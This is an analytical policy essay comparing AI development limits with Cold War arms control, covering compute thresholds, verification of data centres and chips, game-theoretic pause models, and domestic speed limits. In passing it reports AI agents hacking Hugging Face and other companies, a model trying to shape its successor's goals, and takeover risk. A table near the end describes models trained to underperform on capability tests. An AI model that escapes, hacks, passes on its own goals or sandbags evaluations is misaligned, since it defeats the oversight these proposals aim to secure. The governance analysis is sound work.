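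The draft also limits training compute, measured in arithmetic operations. A developer could use up to 10^22 operations to train a model without permission, and up to 10^24 with approval and monitoring. Anything larger would be illegal. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the upper limit. Scher and colleagues chose such a low threshold because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

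Large data centres are about as visible as missile silos, but developers can build them quickly. Finke cites one frontier facility that took around four months to build, while the fastest planned one-gigawatt site would take 12 months. He therefore recommends that a country give four months' notice before leaving an AI agreement, enough time for the others to respond if a country outside the agreement starts catching up. The SALT agreements required six months' notice.

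Better algorithms are the closest counterpart to MIRV because they get more capability from the same chips, just as MIRV got more warheads from the same launchers. If the compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell by two-thirds each year, then after five years a training run at the 10^24 limit would achieve what takes 243 times as much compute today. MIRV multiplied the number of targets American missiles could hit by about four, and the weight each missile could lift limited further growth, but nobody knows how far algorithms can improve.

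Algorithms are also harder to observe than MIRVs. A new missile needed test flights, which the other side could track, whereas a company can secretly improve an algorithm inside its own data centre. An agreement could use a worst-case assumption like the one in SALT II's counting rule, treating every developer as if it used the best known algorithm, and lower the compute limit as algorithms improve. This wouldn't help against a secret breakthrough. Scher and colleagues would restrict the research itself, with interviews and whistleblower protection to help find violations. This would be far more intrusive than counting silos, and would apply to ideas as well as equipment.

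A limit on measured capability would cover improvements from any source. But a developer usually has to train a model before anyone can test it, so the test may find a violation only after the dangerous model exists. Experts also disagree about how to measure capability, as the conflicting estimates of China's lag show. A compute threshold therefore looks like the best main limit, provided that it falls over time. Capability tests would then help to check whether it was falling fast enough.

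### Where the comparison fails

Missile silos have no civilian use, so governments gave up little except military power when they agreed to limit them. The chips that train frontier models can also run medical software or a company's accounts. A strict limit on them could greatly reduce a country's economic growth, and inspectors would have to distinguish permitted from forbidden uses of the same machine. In this respect AI is more like atomic energy in 1946, which people hoped would provide cheap electricity, than the missiles limited in 1972.

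Private companies develop most frontier AI, whereas governments controlled every missile that the treaties covered. To keep a promise to China about AI, the United States would need the legal power to restrain its own companies. Models are also easy to copy. The Soviet Union could cut up a bomber and leave the pieces in the open for American satellites to photograph, but no country could prove in this way that it had deleted the last copy of a model. A limit on training would do little about models that already exist.

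The most important difference is how much a violation would matter, which is why Aschenbrenner fears breakout from an AI treaty more than from the nuclear ones. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that extra nuclear weapons lose much of their strategic value once a country can retaliate after a surprise attack, but they see no obvious point at which this would happen with AI. If Aschenbrenner is right, verification of an AI agreement would have to detect much smaller violations than it did under SALT, though the Cold War treaties are a better guide if AI's advantages are more gradual.

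An agreement on superintelligence would also have to come before anyone had built it, while nuclear limits applied to weapons that already existed. This could make agreement easier, since neither side would have to give up a weapon it had, as the United States would have done under the Baruch Plan. But it also makes the danger harder to agree on. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues think the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in keeping others from getting the bomb. They think a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers reach a similar understanding. Nuclear negotiators knew what one bomb had done to Hiroshima, but Zaidi and Dafoe warn that governments may have to decide about AI without such a clear example.

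## How compliance is checked, from missile silos to data centres

Arms control verification has to detect significant violations early enough for the other side to respond. No inspection system finds every violation, and treaties have never needed one that did. A dozen hidden Soviet missiles would have changed little in 1980, when each side already had more than a thousand. Several hundred would have mattered, but they would have taken years to build, giving satellites many chances to spot them.

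The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that countries aren't diverting material to make bombs. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes the agency's numerical criteria. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for one weapon, and it schedules inspections every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a country could turn a site's material into a bomb. For the most sensitive material, it aims for at least a 90% chance of detecting a diversion.

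An AI agreement would need similar figures. Its parties would have to decide how much forbidden development is enough to matter and estimate the response window, which is the time a party has to act on a rival's breakout before the rival's gain becomes decisive.

### From satellites to inspectors

The United States and the Soviet Union accepted the least intrusive methods first. During the SALT I talks the Soviet side rejected inspections because it feared espionage, so each country relied on its own satellites, radar and spies. Governments fairly easily accept promises not to interfere with this monitoring, like the one in SALT I. Such promises rule out, for example, jamming a satellite or covering a mobile missile with a net. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, recalled that non-interference was one of the first points the two sides settled.

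The INF Treaty of 1987 required each side to tell the other how many of the banned missiles it had, where they were and how big they were, and to report their destruction. This detail makes a false declaration easier to expose. If a government declares only a national total, inspectors would have to visit most of its bases to prove the figure wrong, whereas a single visit may be enough if it declares a figure for each base.

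The same treaty let inspectors onto the other side's territory. About 30 American monitors lived beside a missile plant in Votkinsk, in Russia, and Soviet monitors did the same in Utah. They weren't allowed inside, but a monitored fence meant that large objects could leave only through a few gates, where the monitors measured or weighed anything big enough to hold a banned missile and X-rayed it if necessary. The banned SS-20 looked the same from outside as the SS-25, which the treaty allowed, so inspectors told them apart with a neutron detector (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*).

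New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Inspectors counted the warheads on a missile through a soft cover, which showed how many there were but hid their design. The treaty dropped resident monitors, reportedly because they had been expensive and not very useful. Inspections last only as long as both governments want them. Russia suspended its part in New START's transparency measures a year after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*.

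Baker found no known major failure in the strongest systems for checking nuclear treaties. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because neither superpower is widely thought to have tried the most serious violation, keeping far more long-range weapons than the treaties allowed. Weaker systems did fail, as in Iraq, which before 1991 came close to building a bomb in buildings next to sites that IAEA inspectors visited. Iraq's agreement with the agency covered the sites it had declared and gave inspectors little power to look for secret ones. An AI agreement that checked only the data centres on each country's own list would have the same gap.

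### Why arms control is rare

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that fear of secret cheating can't fully explain why countries so seldom limit their weapons. A country could always prove that it was complying by giving inspectors enough access. But inspectors see more than the weapons they came to check, so someone who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack it.

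In one model of arms control, a country might arm and a rival monitors it. The monitoring must make detection likely enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the rival would gain more by attacking than by keeping the agreement. When no level of monitoring meets both requirements, no agreement is possible.

Even a low chance of detection can deter cheating if a country values the agreement enough. Suppose secret arming costs a country 1 each month, has a 10% chance of succeeding that month, and would bring a gain of 20 if it succeeded. The expected profit from a month of cheating is then 10% × 20 − 1, or 1. If the agreement is worth 5 to the country, and it loses this amount whenever its programme either succeeds or is discovered, a monthly detection chance of about 11% is enough to deter it. If the agreement is worth only 2, the chance has to be about 44%. Spies and satellites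 may be enough to achieve 11%, but 44% may require inspectors, which risks revealing too much.

Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three periods that account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it had nothing to hide, because it believed the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. This left other governments suspicious and contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France wouldn't trust limits on Germany without inspections. The great powers were able to limit their largest warships because spies could count them. For the same reason, most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

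### Does the problem apply to data centres?

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe compared 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use them. Arms control has worked best for weapons such as long-range missiles, which are easy to recognize and have few other uses. It has almost always failed for technologies such as drones and cyber weapons, which look like civilian products and are widely used. With these, inspectors need to look closely to find a violation, so they also see many unrelated secrets.

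AI as a whole fits the second description. Frontier models, however, are trained in huge data centres with thousands of specialized chips, which gives inspectors a narrower target. But from outside, a data centre that trains a new model looks much like one that only runs existing models for customers.

The risk a country takes by allowing inspections depends on what inspectors want to know. The location of a large data centre is hardly a secret, since Epoch AI can estimate its capacity from satellite images, but a complete list would still help a rival plan sabotage. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted this risk for their missile bases, but each also had submarines that could survive an attack, and an AI programme has no equivalent.

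Checking what the chips are doing is much more sensitive, because the machines may hold customers' data, military work and the model itself. Unlike a missile, a model can be copied during an inspection, which could give a rival the advantage that the agreement was supposed to deny it.

Equipment that reports only whether a developer followed the rules would play the same role as the soft cover on a missile. Both countries would have to trust it, which may be difficult. Hatz describes Ding's work on American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China, which found that sharing complex technologies required close technical cooperation and a great deal of trust.

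### Counting chips and finding data centres

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two parts. Inspectors have to confirm that the computing a country declares follows the rules, and that the country isn't doing any large-scale computing it hasn't declared. Large-scale here means thousands of AI chips running for several months.

Checking compliance starts with counting chips. Governments could begin now by requiring owners to declare their chips and comparing the declarations with manufacturers' sales records. Inspectors could then visit a random sample of sites and check serial numbers, as they did with missiles. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, already record for billing how many chips each customer uses and for how long. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 such methods by readiness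 and classes these billing records as usable today. Identity checks on large customers need some engineering but no new science. Billing records don't cover companies that own their chips, though, and one provider can't see what a customer does with another provider.

Tracing chips that companies have already resold or smuggled would take longer than following new ones from the factory. The draft halt treaty by Scher and colleagues would trace them using supply records, intelligence, data on electricity use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Ansari warns that the opportunity to track chips won't last, because chip manufacturing may spread to more countries before anyone has built a good tracking system.

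Large data centres are the easiest part to check. Satellites can photograph them, infrared sensors can detect their heat, and electricity companies know how much power they use. These methods are available now, but they reveal little about what a site is for. Like AI training, a climate simulation draws a lot of power for a long time, and according to Ansari, nobody has published an estimate of how often power data would raise a false alarm.

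These methods also become weaker as sites get smaller. Training BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, used an average of about 150 kilowatts. The largest new data centres use thousands of times as much. Sixteen H100s, the largest group the draft treaty would leave unmonitored, need only about 11 kilowatts before cooling. No satellite will detect them, so enforcing a limit that strict depends on chip records and people who report violations.

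### Checking what the chips are used for

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are being used for. Baker and colleagues propose six methods and think each could eventually verify compliance on its own, so that if one failed, the others would still work.

| Method | How it would work | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a protected record of their own work | Basic versions exist; trustworthy ones need research and perhaps new chips |
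| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined record the data passing between chips | Could be added to existing chips; methods for analysing the data need research |
| Power meters and other sensors | Measurements show how much computing took place in total | Could be added to existing chips; needs research and secure computers for checking |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations safely and privately | Ready |
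| Interviews with staff | Inspectors look for inconsistent accounts | Ready, but staff may lie successfully |
| Intelligence agencies | Spies and intercepted messages reveal violations | In use, but other countries may not believe the results |

Inspectors would combine the sensor readings with a partial rerun of the training. A developer would declare what it had trained and store its code, data and intermediate results. Inspectors would pick parts of the training at random and rerun them on a secure computer that both countries trusted. If the results matched, the declared training had taken place. The sensors would then show whether that training accounted for all the computing at the site. Researchers still have to make sure that a dishonest developer couldn't fake records that would pass this test.

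Software can already recognize AI training from its use of power and networks. Ansari cites a test in which it was 95% accurate, although the operators weren't trying to disguise their jobs. Even at that accuracy, it would raise many false alarms. If 100 out of 10,000 computing jobs were AI training, and the software was wrong 5% of the time about every kind of job, it would catch 95 of the 100 but also flag 495 others. The software is therefore more useful for choosing which sites to inspect than for proving a violation.

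The methods that a treaty needs most are the furthest from ready. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, but engineers designed the counters to find faults, not to resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that secure metering inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. If work began in earnest now, the system would be in place between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Until then, inspectors would need regular physical access to the machines, as the draft treaty provides. Ansari argues that the chips needn't be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves traces, which is how the IAEA's seals work.

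### Checking limits on research

A treaty that also limited research would be the hardest to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the algorithmic improvements behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out around half of these improvements with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. The draft treaty would leave groups of 16 H100s unmonitored, so checks on chips would not reveal such work.

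Small experiments aren't enough to advance the frontier, however, because many ideas that work on a small scale fail on a large one. Testing them on a large scale takes far more chips, which makes detection easier. Scher also estimates that only tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough for inspectors to concentrate on them and their employers.

He lists 28 possible measures. Governments could introduce several as soon as a treaty took effect, because they need laws more than inventions:

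- Whistleblowers could receive rewards and, if necessary, asylum for their families. The American agency that regulates financial markets pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.
- Auditors could work full-time inside AI companies, as government inspectors have done at American nuclear power plants since 1978.
- Inspectors could interview researchers, as the treaty that bans chemical weapons allows at chemical plants.

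AI could also screen a company's code for forbidden research and report only its conclusion, which would protect trade secrets. Programmers already use similar tools to find errors. Inspectors would have to know that the AI had seen all the relevant code and that nobody could trick it. Researchers haven't found a way to make any current model impossible to trick, and nobody can sensibly predict when they will.

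An AI researcher is easy to copy and much harder to find than a human one, particularly if it can run on ordinary computers, but people would object less to constant surveillance of AI systems than of scientists. Scher guesses that a legal ban would reduce work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, mainly because most people and investors obey the law. He calls the figure speculative. A secret state project would be an exception, because the government that passed the law would be breaking it.

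### Are the difficulties manageable?

Baker argued in 2023 that, with enough preparation, checking limits on large-scale AI training would be no harder than problems that nuclear inspectors had already solved. Countries worried about secrets in the nuclear case too, yet they let foreign inspectors stand near missiles and uranium centrifuges. Checking AI training looked likely to cost about the same as nuclear inspections or less, and the IAEA spent only about $150 million on its inspections in 2022. Baker pointed out that every strong nuclear verification system grew out of a weaker one. Governments once considered unannounced inspections an intolerable breach of sovereignty but later accepted them. He therefore recommended starting with an incomplete system that countries could strengthen quickly if they became more worried.

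Fujimoto and Benz are less optimistic. Nuclear inspectors measure physical things such as neutrons, and any trained expert can repeat the measurement. No comparable instrument can show that an AI system is safe before it does harm. Baker could reply that a treaty could limit the amount of training, which is measurable, without requiring proof of safety. That is a good answer for a limit on compute, but not for a rule that requires developers to show that a model is safe. A limit on compute also doesn't cover improvements in algorithms, which Baker acknowledges are harder to track than chips.

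Baker's conclusion depended on preparations that governments and companies have mostly not made. In 2025 he and his colleagues still expected that a determined state could get around the technical methods until research made substantial progress, and in 2026 Ansari rated secure metering as still needing research. An agreement signed today would have to rely on satellites, records, informants and inspectors with access to the buildings. These could probably reveal a very large secret project but would be much less reliable against a smaller one. How useful it is to find either depends on how much time is left to respond.

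### The response window shrinks

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan works out how long two rivals could keep to a pause if each might secretly resume development. His model has a leader and a follower that is six months behind. At first, 81% of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader and the rest from its own research.

If the leader halts, the follower has less and less to copy as it gets closer, so it slows down. It needs 12 months to draw level instead of six. In a simpler version with constant research speeds, the catch-up time is the original lag multiplied by

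(1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*)/*u*,

where *u* is the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research at the moment of the halt. If copying supplies 80% of progress, *u* is 4 and the multiplier is about 2. Gan didn't discover the 12 months, however. He took this figure and the six-month lag from the AI Futures Project, and chose the amount of copying so that the model would match them.

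During a pause, both countries' models stay as they are but their stocks of chips keep growing. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so the later a follower breaks the agreement, the more compute it has and the sooner it catches up. After a 12-month pause it needs 8.6 months to catch up, and after 24 months it needs only 5.7. The leader's models are as far ahead as before the pause, but the leader has less time to respond.

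### How much monitoring an agreement needs

Gan then asks how much monitoring would deter a breakout. He gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that breaks out successfully gets 3.2, while a rival that stays paused gets 0.6. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, so both would race without monitoring.

If monitors discover a breakout in time, the other country resumes development and both get 1.0. The threat to resume is believable because the other country would get only 0.6 by waiting. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it isn't caught in time and 1.0 if it is, so keeping the agreement, which is worth 2.5, is better when the chance of being caught is at least 32%.

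The chance of discovery depends on the response window and on how intensively the monitors look. With a 12-month window, a 32% chance requires monitors who would take an average of 31 months to discover a breakout. As the window shrinks, they have to be faster, and faster monitoring costs more:

| Month of the pause | Response window | Average time to discovery that still deters | Payoff from the agreement after monitoring costs |
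|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 27 months | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 neither country would pay for the agreement. Before monitoring costs, a mutual pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so 1.5 is the most either country would spend on monitoring. In Gan's example, that buys monitoring that takes an average of 18 months to discover cheating, which deters cheating only if the response window is at least 6.9 months. The window shrinks to 6.9 months at month 18.9, so voluntary cooperation can't last beyond that month.

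If monitoring cost half as much, a window of 3.4 months would be enough and cooperation could last until month 31.8. Gan's pause ends at month 36, so by month 31.8 a follower would have too little time to catch up before the leader resumed anyway. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries couldn't reach an agreement at all. A slow response also shortens the agreement, with cooperation ending at month 14.8 if the leader needed one month to restart its programme and at month 10.9 if it needed two.

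If the follower promised to match the leader's safety research, the pause would be safer and so more valuable to both. If inspectors could check that promise cheaply, cooperation could last until month 25.5. All these periods are much shorter than the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A.

### How far to trust the dates

The payoffs and the cost of monitoring are illustrative, so month 18.9 isn't a forecast. The model is more useful for showing what lengthens or shortens an agreement.

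One weakness is its low standard for monitoring. A 32% chance of discovery is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average, but a country that cheated anyway would go undetected 68% of the time. Governments that fear a decisive advantage would probably want something closer to the IAEA's 90%. To reach that within a 12-month window, monitors would need to discover cheating in about five months on average. At Gan's prices, this would cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. Monitoring would have to become about 70% cheaper before the pause could begin.

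The follower may also be stronger than Gan assumes. Gan sets the speed of the follower's own research at what it would be with only 1.7% of the leader's compute. If that research were about twice as fast and the follower copied correspondingly less, cooperation would last only until month 8. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and at the baseline cost no agreement could start. Chip controls on China therefore give the United States more time to respond to a breakout, although Beijing objects to them.

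Other assumptions are too pessimistic. Gan treats the follower's breakout as decisive once the follower overtakes the paused leader. But if the leader restarted on schedule at month 36, it would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists. If only that final milestone matters, a breakout by the follower would be much less dangerous.

Fear of AI can also undermine the agreement. If governments believed the risks in Gan's underlying scenario, where a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, a leader that discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race. The follower would know this, so monitoring wouldn't deter it from cheating. By Gan's calculation, the threat to resume racing becomes believable only after six months of safety research have made a race less deadly. Cooperation could then last from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

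The model leaves out false alarms and the risk that monitoring exposes secrets. Coe and Vaynman's work suggests that the second omission is serious, because a country might refuse even cheap monitoring if it made an attack or the theft of an AI model easier. Protecting secrets could therefore help an agreement as much as making monitoring cheaper.

The response window shrinks because compute keeps growing, and an agreement could limit that growth too. If both countries stopped adding chips when the pause began, the follower would need more than 12 months to catch up at any point during it. Inspectors who were already counting chips could check this limit with little extra work. But the countries would also have to give up new chips for civilian uses, a much larger sacrifice than pausing the training of frontier models.

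## Slowing down inside one country: pledges, thresholds and speed limits

A government can slow its own AI companies without a rival's consent, and companies can also slow down voluntarily. *Pacing the Frontier*, which company employees signed in July 2026, requested American support for an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing the whole frontier, because nobody had them. It said that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that society might need the option to buy time. It didn't yet ask any government or company to slow down.

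The signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and a Google vice-president responsible for AI safety. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helped establish common knowledge, meaning that people know something and know that everyone else knows it too. This is valuable in a stag hunt, because a developer holds back only if it expects its rivals to do the same. But employees can't commit their employers, and the statement left open what pacing would involve. In November, Leicht (2026) still wrote in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that "no one knows what that means", and warned that policymakers would adopt a flawed version if nobody worked out a better one.

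### Amodei's plan

In September Amodei proposed three steps, which he said needn't happen in strict order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
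3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

His most specific fear was about agents like those that attacked Hugging Face. He thought that within six to 12 months, a more capable group that behaved as badly could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

In his November essay, Amodei gave three reasons for rejecting a halt: authoritarian states might build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. The first is an argument against one country halting alone. The other two would count even against a worldwide halt, but supporters of a halt don't share his confidence that AI can be built safely.

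The November essay also outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh summarizes its five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed testers would test models, with the power to block internal training as well as releases.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, much as bank supervisors do.
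- Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- Companies couldn't train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

Anthropic has started to do some of this voluntarily. It now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to make future models more capable. It also postponed pre-training its next model (the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) from November to January at the earliest. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional staff to safety and security work. OpenAI's leaders say their company paused the training and evaluation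 of its top models in September, and that this also set it back against competitors. Unlike the September statements, these are actual delays, but both are reported by the companies themselves.

### Thresholds in automated research

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, responded to the July statement by proposing that the government decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. The government would leave companies alone until one crossed a threshold, then encourage that company to move chips and staff from the risky research to safety work, defences against AI-enabled attacks, or serving customers with existing models.

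IFP hopes concrete thresholds will let people with different forecasts compromise. Someone who doubts that AI will greatly speed up its own development can accept such a rule because they expect it never to apply. IFP doesn't think the current level of automation justifies a slowdown, but it wants CAISI, the government's testing centre, to draft guidelines now and to have a budget of at least $84 million a year.

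It may be hard to tell when a company has crossed a threshold. Anthropic said in the autumn that it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, and in November METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. But according to IFP, Epoch AI's tests had shown no recent acceleration in general capabilities up to August. Outsiders also see little of what happens inside companies. IFP says neither California's nor New York's frontier AI law would have required OpenAI to disclose that an internal model had reached the open internet and hacked other companies.

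Under an earlier scheme, *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), a developer whose model failed a set of tests for dangerous capabilities would pause certain work. Other developers would hear of the failure and pause related work too. They would resume only after reaching certain safety thresholds. A company would lose less by reporting a failure, since its rivals would have to stop as well.

### A cap on assessed risk

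The AI Futures Project argues that speed is an imperfect stand-in for danger and would prefer to cap the danger itself. Several outside organizations with access to a company's systems would each estimate the chance that the company's work in the coming period leads to an irreversible AI takeover. The government would average these estimates, using the same weights for every company, and require the result to stay below a limit such as 1% a month.

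That limit is very high. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the chance of disaster would be 1 − 0.99^54, or about 42%. Over 30 months it would be about 60%, so a longer dangerous period would require a lower monthly limit. The AI Futures Project itself contrasts the figure with American aviation rules, which allow one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. It chose 1% as an example of what the United States might achieve alone while staying ahead of China, and thinks even this could be extremely difficult.

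A risk cap rewards companies for becoming safer as well as for slowing down. A company could earn the right to continue by choosing a less efficient design whose reasoning people can read, or by withdrawing a model that it caught trying to shape its successor's goals. But the risk estimates depend on judgement. Companies would press the assessors to lower them, and a government could use them to punish a company it disliked, and the bias would be very hard to prove.

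Because the assessors would take time to organize, the AI Futures Project would start with cruder rules. The government could impose a temporary pause almost at once by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. Minimum shares could then replace the pause, for example 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves 5% for making models more capable. Companies would also have to publish nearly all their safety results. The regulator then wouldn't need to decide whether each experiment was really about safety, because a company that used the safety share to improve its models would be using its own compute to help its competitors.

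The AI Futures Project assumes that the published safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute. By the formula in Gan's study of competing companies, cutting capability research from 50% to 10% of compute would lengthen the takeoff from 18 months to about 28. Such a deep cut has only a modest effect because compute keeps growing in Gan's model, and quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of research.

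### A speed limit on self-improvement

Amodei's waiting period is meant to slow the loop in which each model helps build the next. A 14-day wait lets a new model join this loop at most 26 times a year, however fast AI research becomes. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which he wants in law, reduces that to four to six times a year. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies might use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier, which would allow a new model to join little more than once a year.

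A fixed wait slows development only slightly while progress is slow, but much more as progress speeds up. Waiting 14 days adds about 4% to the time between generations of models if each takes a year to build, and doubles it if each takes two weeks. The AI Futures Project sees two further advantages in its nine-month version. It would delay when an AI could sabotage research or pass its own goals to its successor, and the public would probably get each model before its developer used it for research, which would help society prepare.

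The real delay would be shorter than these figures suggest, because researchers could keep using older models during the wait. This is probably one reason Lifland expected even the longer wait to postpone fully automated AI research by only about two months.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the shortness of Anthropic's own 14-day wait to pressure from investors and competitors. A company acting alone has reason to choose a milder limit than the one it wants everyone to obey, since it bears the whole disadvantage of slowing down and its rivals may not follow. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says it may get longer.

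### A ceiling on a measured score

OpenAI's leaders want companies to agree on how far AI may advance before they show that they can control it. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Each step up would first require safeguards, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Eight days before Altman and Brockman's call, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as a measure.

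Perplexity is a score for how well a pre-trained model predicts text. The model reads a passage it has never seen and, at each point, gives a probability *p* to the fragment of text that actually comes next. The average of −ln *p* is called the loss, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely continuations. Lower scores are better, so a limit on capability sets a minimum perplexity.

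OpenAI tests its models on private code that it keeps out of their training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 (a perplexity of 2.7). OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.1). Under the proposal from Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, companies wouldn't cross a first limit until their methods for monitoring AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone.

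Loss has the advantage that a company can calculate it before turning the model into an agent or giving it to anyone, whereas most tests of dangerous abilities need a more finished system.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. Like Pachocki, he had signed the July statement, but he objected to this way of carrying it out for two reasons. Each company measures the loss on its own code, so nobody can compare the scores. A limit on pre-training would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for successful answers and that Anthropic thinks may be more dangerous. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but o1, which reasons at length before it answers, scores 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index, compared with 127 for GPT-4o.

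Outside evaluators could make the scores comparable by testing every company's models on the same secret text. But a perplexity limit would still miss the difference in capability between GPT-4o and o1. Like SALT I, which didn't restrict MIRVs, it would limit one route to greater power and leave another open. Perplexity is therefore more useful as one limit among several than as the only one.

### The White House accord and Congress

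On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, agreeing to four layers of safety controls and audits. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the commitments as voluntary and says they include internal controls and oversight by company boards. Amodei welcomed the accord for advocating steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

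The accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan doesn't expect it to slow the race, because checking a company's safeguards doesn't change what the company gains by finishing first. Audits could still make AI safer at a given speed. If auditors could stop a dangerous project, audits would also discourage rushing, because a company that rushed would risk a long delay. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

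Most of the bills IFP describes would produce information without imposing a speed limit. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would require developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours and to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require a report when an internal model showed, without prompting, that it could substantially speed up or automate AI research. A government would need this kind of information to use IFP's thresholds.

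According to IFP, the FRONTIER Act also goes well beyond disclosure. The law Amodei outlined in November would limit pace directly, through its waiting period and capability thresholds, but it is an early set of principles, not a bill before Congress.

None of these proposals is law. Parekh notes that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

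### Competition law and incumbents

American competition law forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict output, and a joint promise to delay better products could look like such an agreement. A safety motive might not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineering society that had banned competitive bidding, even though the society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous structures. Amodei accepts that some of the most useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.

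OpenAI's ceiling is the most exposed to this problem because it would begin as an agreement between companies. A law would largely avoid the problem, since each company would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with its rivals. A company that delays its own model, as Anthropic did, also avoids it because it makes no agreement with other companies.

Large companies might also welcome rules that smaller ones can't afford. Limits on the frontier hold back the leaders first and give followers time to catch up, but the details could still favour incumbents. A new company with few customers couldn't use 70% of its compute to serve them, so it would have to leave many of its chips idle. Amodei would exempt companies well behind the frontier, but a newcomer would face the rule just as it became a serious competitor. IFP would accept a policy only if it didn't concentrate power in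 a small set of companies.

### Gaming the measures

Every design gives companies something to manipulate. The AI Futures Project discusses several of the tricks and remedies in this table, while those for waiting periods and perplexity follow from how the limits work:

| Limit | How a company might get round it | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold in automated research | Train a model to do badly on tests of research ability | Retrain the model on research tasks to reveal its ability; search company records for signs of such training |
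| Minimum shares of compute | Let an outside firm run the model as a customer and send back its output as training data | Ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data; protect whistleblowers |
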